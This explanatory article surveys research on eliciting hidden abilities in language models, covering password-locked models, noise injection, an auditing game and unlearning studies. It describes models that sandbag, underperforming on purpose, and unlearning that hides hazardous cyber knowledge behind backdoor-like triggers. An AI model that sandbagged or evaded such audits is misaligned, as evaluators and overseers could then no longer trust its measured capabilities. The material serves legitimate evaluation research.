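The ten answers can't have taught the model 600 facts. This argument is weaker for skills that follow from a short rule, because a model that has never added in base 8 might learn how from a few worked examples and then answer thousands of new questions.

The number of changed weights is a poor substitute for this calculation, because even a very local edit can add something the model didn't have. ROME, for example, inserts a new fact by editing a single MLP.

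### When fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning can teach a model as well as reveal what it already knows, especially when the examples are numerous or cover the same material as the test. The most direct control is to test the model on facts that can't be inferred from the examples. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this with models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove and tested them on others. Accuracy on the others returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article.

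Another control applies the same fine-tuning to a comparable model that never had the ability, for example because its training data left out the subject. If the suspect model's score rises from 30% to 70% and the comparison model's from 30% to 35%, learning from the fine-tuning examples explains about 5 points of the suspect model's 40-point gain. Plotting the score against the number of examples also helps. A jump after one or two examples followed by a plateau suggests that the fine-tuning revealed an existing ability, while a slow climb suggests that the model is learning.

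### Password-locked models

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the true ability that an elicitation method is supposed to reach. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built model organisms with a known hidden ability. They fine-tuned each model on two kinds of example:

(prompt, weak answer)

(password + prompt + password, strong answer)

The weak answers came from a much smaller model. For programming, a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to imitate the one-billion-parameter Pythia unless the prompt contained the password, an ordinary sentence saying that the problem was special. Most of the prompts with weak answers contained some other irrelevant sentence as a false password, so the model couldn't learn to treat any added sentence as the password.

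The researchers then tried to unlock the models without the password, by fine-tuning them on good answers.

| Task | Examples needed | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Often one | Close to the level with the password |
| Competition maths | Often one | Close to the level with the password |
| Explaining a bug in code | A few | Well short of that level with reference explanations, close to it with the strong model's own |
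| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | A few hundred | Close to the level with the password |

The exam questions probably needed more examples because a single-letter answer shows the model less about how to respond than a worked solution does.

Models locked on both programming and maths also recovered both abilities after fine-tuning on only one subject, even when each subject had its own password. This is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning revealed an existing ability, because a few hundred C++ programs are unlikely to teach a model algebra. Fine-tuning seems to have made the models give their best answers in general.

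Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the weak answers, which contain nothing useful to learn. Surprisingly, this raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks, so some of the locks were a little fragile. The increase was much too small to explain the main result.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, the unlocked models did better than Llama but often remained far below their real ability, however many examples they received. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions from such a test. The same problem affects any model that is better at a task than the people or models available to demonstrate it.

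A tester who can't produce good answers may still be able to recognise them. In one version of reinforcement learning, researchers sampled 640 answers from the locked model, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining bugs. It did poorly on maths when the locked model imitated Pythia, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. A 5% success rate yields about 32 correct answers in 640 attempts, but at 0.01% most rounds yield none.

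These locks may be easier to open than natural ones, because the researchers first trained the ability to be strong and then added the locks by fine-tuning. To check whether this mattered, they trained small transformers on chains of simple functions, locking some of the models from the start of training. These models could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards. The experiment provides little evidence about cases where a developer tries to make a model resist fine-tuning, or where a model's reasons for failing vary with the context.

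### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning needs good answers, or at least a way to grade them. A cruder intervention adds a small random number to every weight:

W̃ = W + ε, with each εᵢⱼ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

Adding noise to a model usually makes it perform worse. But a sandbagging model is able to answer well and has to do something extra to avoid doing so, and noise may disrupt that extra step more easily than the ability itself.

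*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports tests on models instructed to underperform and on password-locked models. The researchers raised the noise level σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with only five random draws of noise, and some amount of noise improved every sandbagging model's score. A single trial was often enough to distinguish a sandbagging model from its ordinary version. In 61% to 100% of trials, depending on the model, the sandbagging version improved by more than the ordinary version did in any trial. Noise never improved the password-locked models when the prompt contained the password, so it wasn't adding ability to models that were already performing as well as they could.

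The noise is random, so it contains no information about the answers. Choosing the best of the roughly 500 altered models adds at most log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, far less than teaching a subject would take. In this respect, the method gives clearer evidence of a hidden ability than fine-tuning does.

However, a rise in score isn't always a sign of ability. A model that deliberately picks wrong answers might score 5% on four-choice questions. Noise strong enough to wreck the model would make it answer at random, which would raise its score to 25%. A rise shows that the model knows the subject only if it takes the score well above chance. A genuinely weak model with the same starting score would be a useful extra control, since a low score leaves more room for improvement whatever its cause.

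The right amount of noise also varied. The experiments showed no consistent rule for predicting it from the model and the benchmark, so a tester has to try many levels. A model that doesn't improve may be honest, or its underperformance may withstand noise as well as its knowledge does.

### An auditing game for sandbagging

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind test that the UK AI Security Institute ran that year. A red team prepared ten model organisms, some of which hid abilities, and a blue team tried to identify the ones that did.

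The blue team could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the hidden performance, much as in the password experiments, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a rise in score was poor evidence of sandbagging. This matters less to a tester who only wants to know how capable the model can be, since the higher score is the relevant one either way.

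Sparse autoencoders, sandbagging probes, and fuzzing (a form of noise injection) all showed promise, but the researchers explored them only after the game had ended and they knew which models were sandbagging. Suppose that five of the ten models were. A meaningless measurement would have a 1 in 252 chance of ranking those five above the other five. A researcher who knew the answers and tried 50 independent measurements of this kind would have about an 18% chance of finding one that separated the groups perfectly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore warns against treating these later successes as proof that the methods would have won the game.

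The game also had only one blue team and ten models, too few to measure a detection rate. AI agents can repeat such audits, as they did in AuditBench, but at the end of 2025 the researchers who ran the sandbagging game still considered humans better at detection.

### What unlearning leaves behind

A low score can also be the intended result of training. Developers use unlearning to reduce the risk that a model will help with hacking or weapons, and often judge its success by how far the model's score falls on questions about those subjects. The score can't show whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only made it harder to elicit.

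In a November 2026 study for Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap examined open-weight models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

Part of the evidence comes from changing only how the models give their answers. In the usual test, the models choose a letter from A to D, and some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Random ranking would put the correct answer first on about a quarter of the questions, unless the wording made it easy to spot. Running the same test on a model that never learned the subject would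 show how much the wording helps.

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after unlearning and found that some unlearning methods create mechanisms resembling backdoors, in which text about the forbidden subject acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's computation. Other unlearning methods let the answer form in the middle layers and suppressed it near the output. In some of the models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again.

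Restoring old settings gives weaker evidence of a hidden ability than adding noise does, because the old settings could themselves contain the missing knowledge. A companion study makes this unlikely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong. If facts are spread across many neurons, a few dozen neurons probably can't hold the answers to many unrelated questions, although they could easily hold a switch that blocks those answers.

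The concealment resulted from how developers had trained the models, so the models weren't sandbagging in the sense of choosing to fail. Hiding knowledge still has some value if it stops ordinary users from getting dangerous answers, but it offers less protection when a model's weights are public and anyone can alter them. The nine models that didn't pass the probability test may have lost the knowledge, or their training may have hidden it from that test too. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were among those that seemed to rely on a trigger.

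### The repair of a small Qwen model

In another case, from November 2026, the obstacle was an unintended fault. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

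The post presents this as evidence that language models can read and write the weights of other networks. Astra did this with some small game-playing networks, but Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra used a different technique on Qwen. It wrote Python programs and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems and texts.

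Qwen's difficulty was that it got stuck repeating itself. On 93.0% of the problems it was still writing when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the repair step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles. The difference of means between the two kinds gave a direction u for looping. For some of the MLP neurons, Astra then changed w, the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream:

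w̃ = w − α(u·w)u

With α = 1, the neuron no longer adds anything along u. With α = 6, the edit reverses its contribution, so a neuron that used to add 2 along u now adds 2 − 12 = −10. Astra tried several versions on practice problems.

| Edit to two layers | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| All neurons, α = 1 | 33% |
| All neurons, α = 3 | 48% |
| 64 neurons per layer, α = 6 | 55% |
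| Random direction | 12.5% |

Each version ran on a new batch of problems, so small differences mean little, but the random direction clearly did not have the same effect.

Researchers at the University of California San Diego showed that the edit is a form of steering. Every altered neuron changes only along u, so the edit adds u in an amount that depends on the token, much as the rank-1 adapter did with its vector in the emergent misalignment experiments. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, improved the result further by training a vector that sets this amount. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own output, so Astra's choice of examples was a real contribution, although its prompt had already listed looping as a possible problem.

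The evidence that Qwen could already do the mathematics is strong. The edit steers the model away from repetition and contains nothing recognisable as a mathematical method. The share of answers that finished within the limit rose by about 60 percentage points and the mathematics score by 40, so roughly two-thirds of the newly finished answers were correct. Qwen's score for following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, as expected if looping had been hurting performance on every kind of task. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, the mathematics score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls the Gemma result a fair negative control and concludes that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle without adding ability.

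Maier also notes that the post doesn't compare the edit with simpler ways to stop the loops. One is to switch off Qwen's long "thinking" mode, which its developers leave off by default. The unedited model then scores 44–52% with the same token limit, according to an independent test cited in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, Qwen already had the ability before the edit, and a tester could have found it by changing one setting.

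The edited model's 48.1% lies inside that range, so it isn't evidence that the edit brought out any ability that the default setting didn't. To look for a deeper latent ability, a researcher could collect the problems that unedited Qwen repeatedly fails with thinking off, and check whether the edited model solves them with thinking on. Solving them would suggest that the loops had been hiding an ability to solve problems that need longer reasoning.
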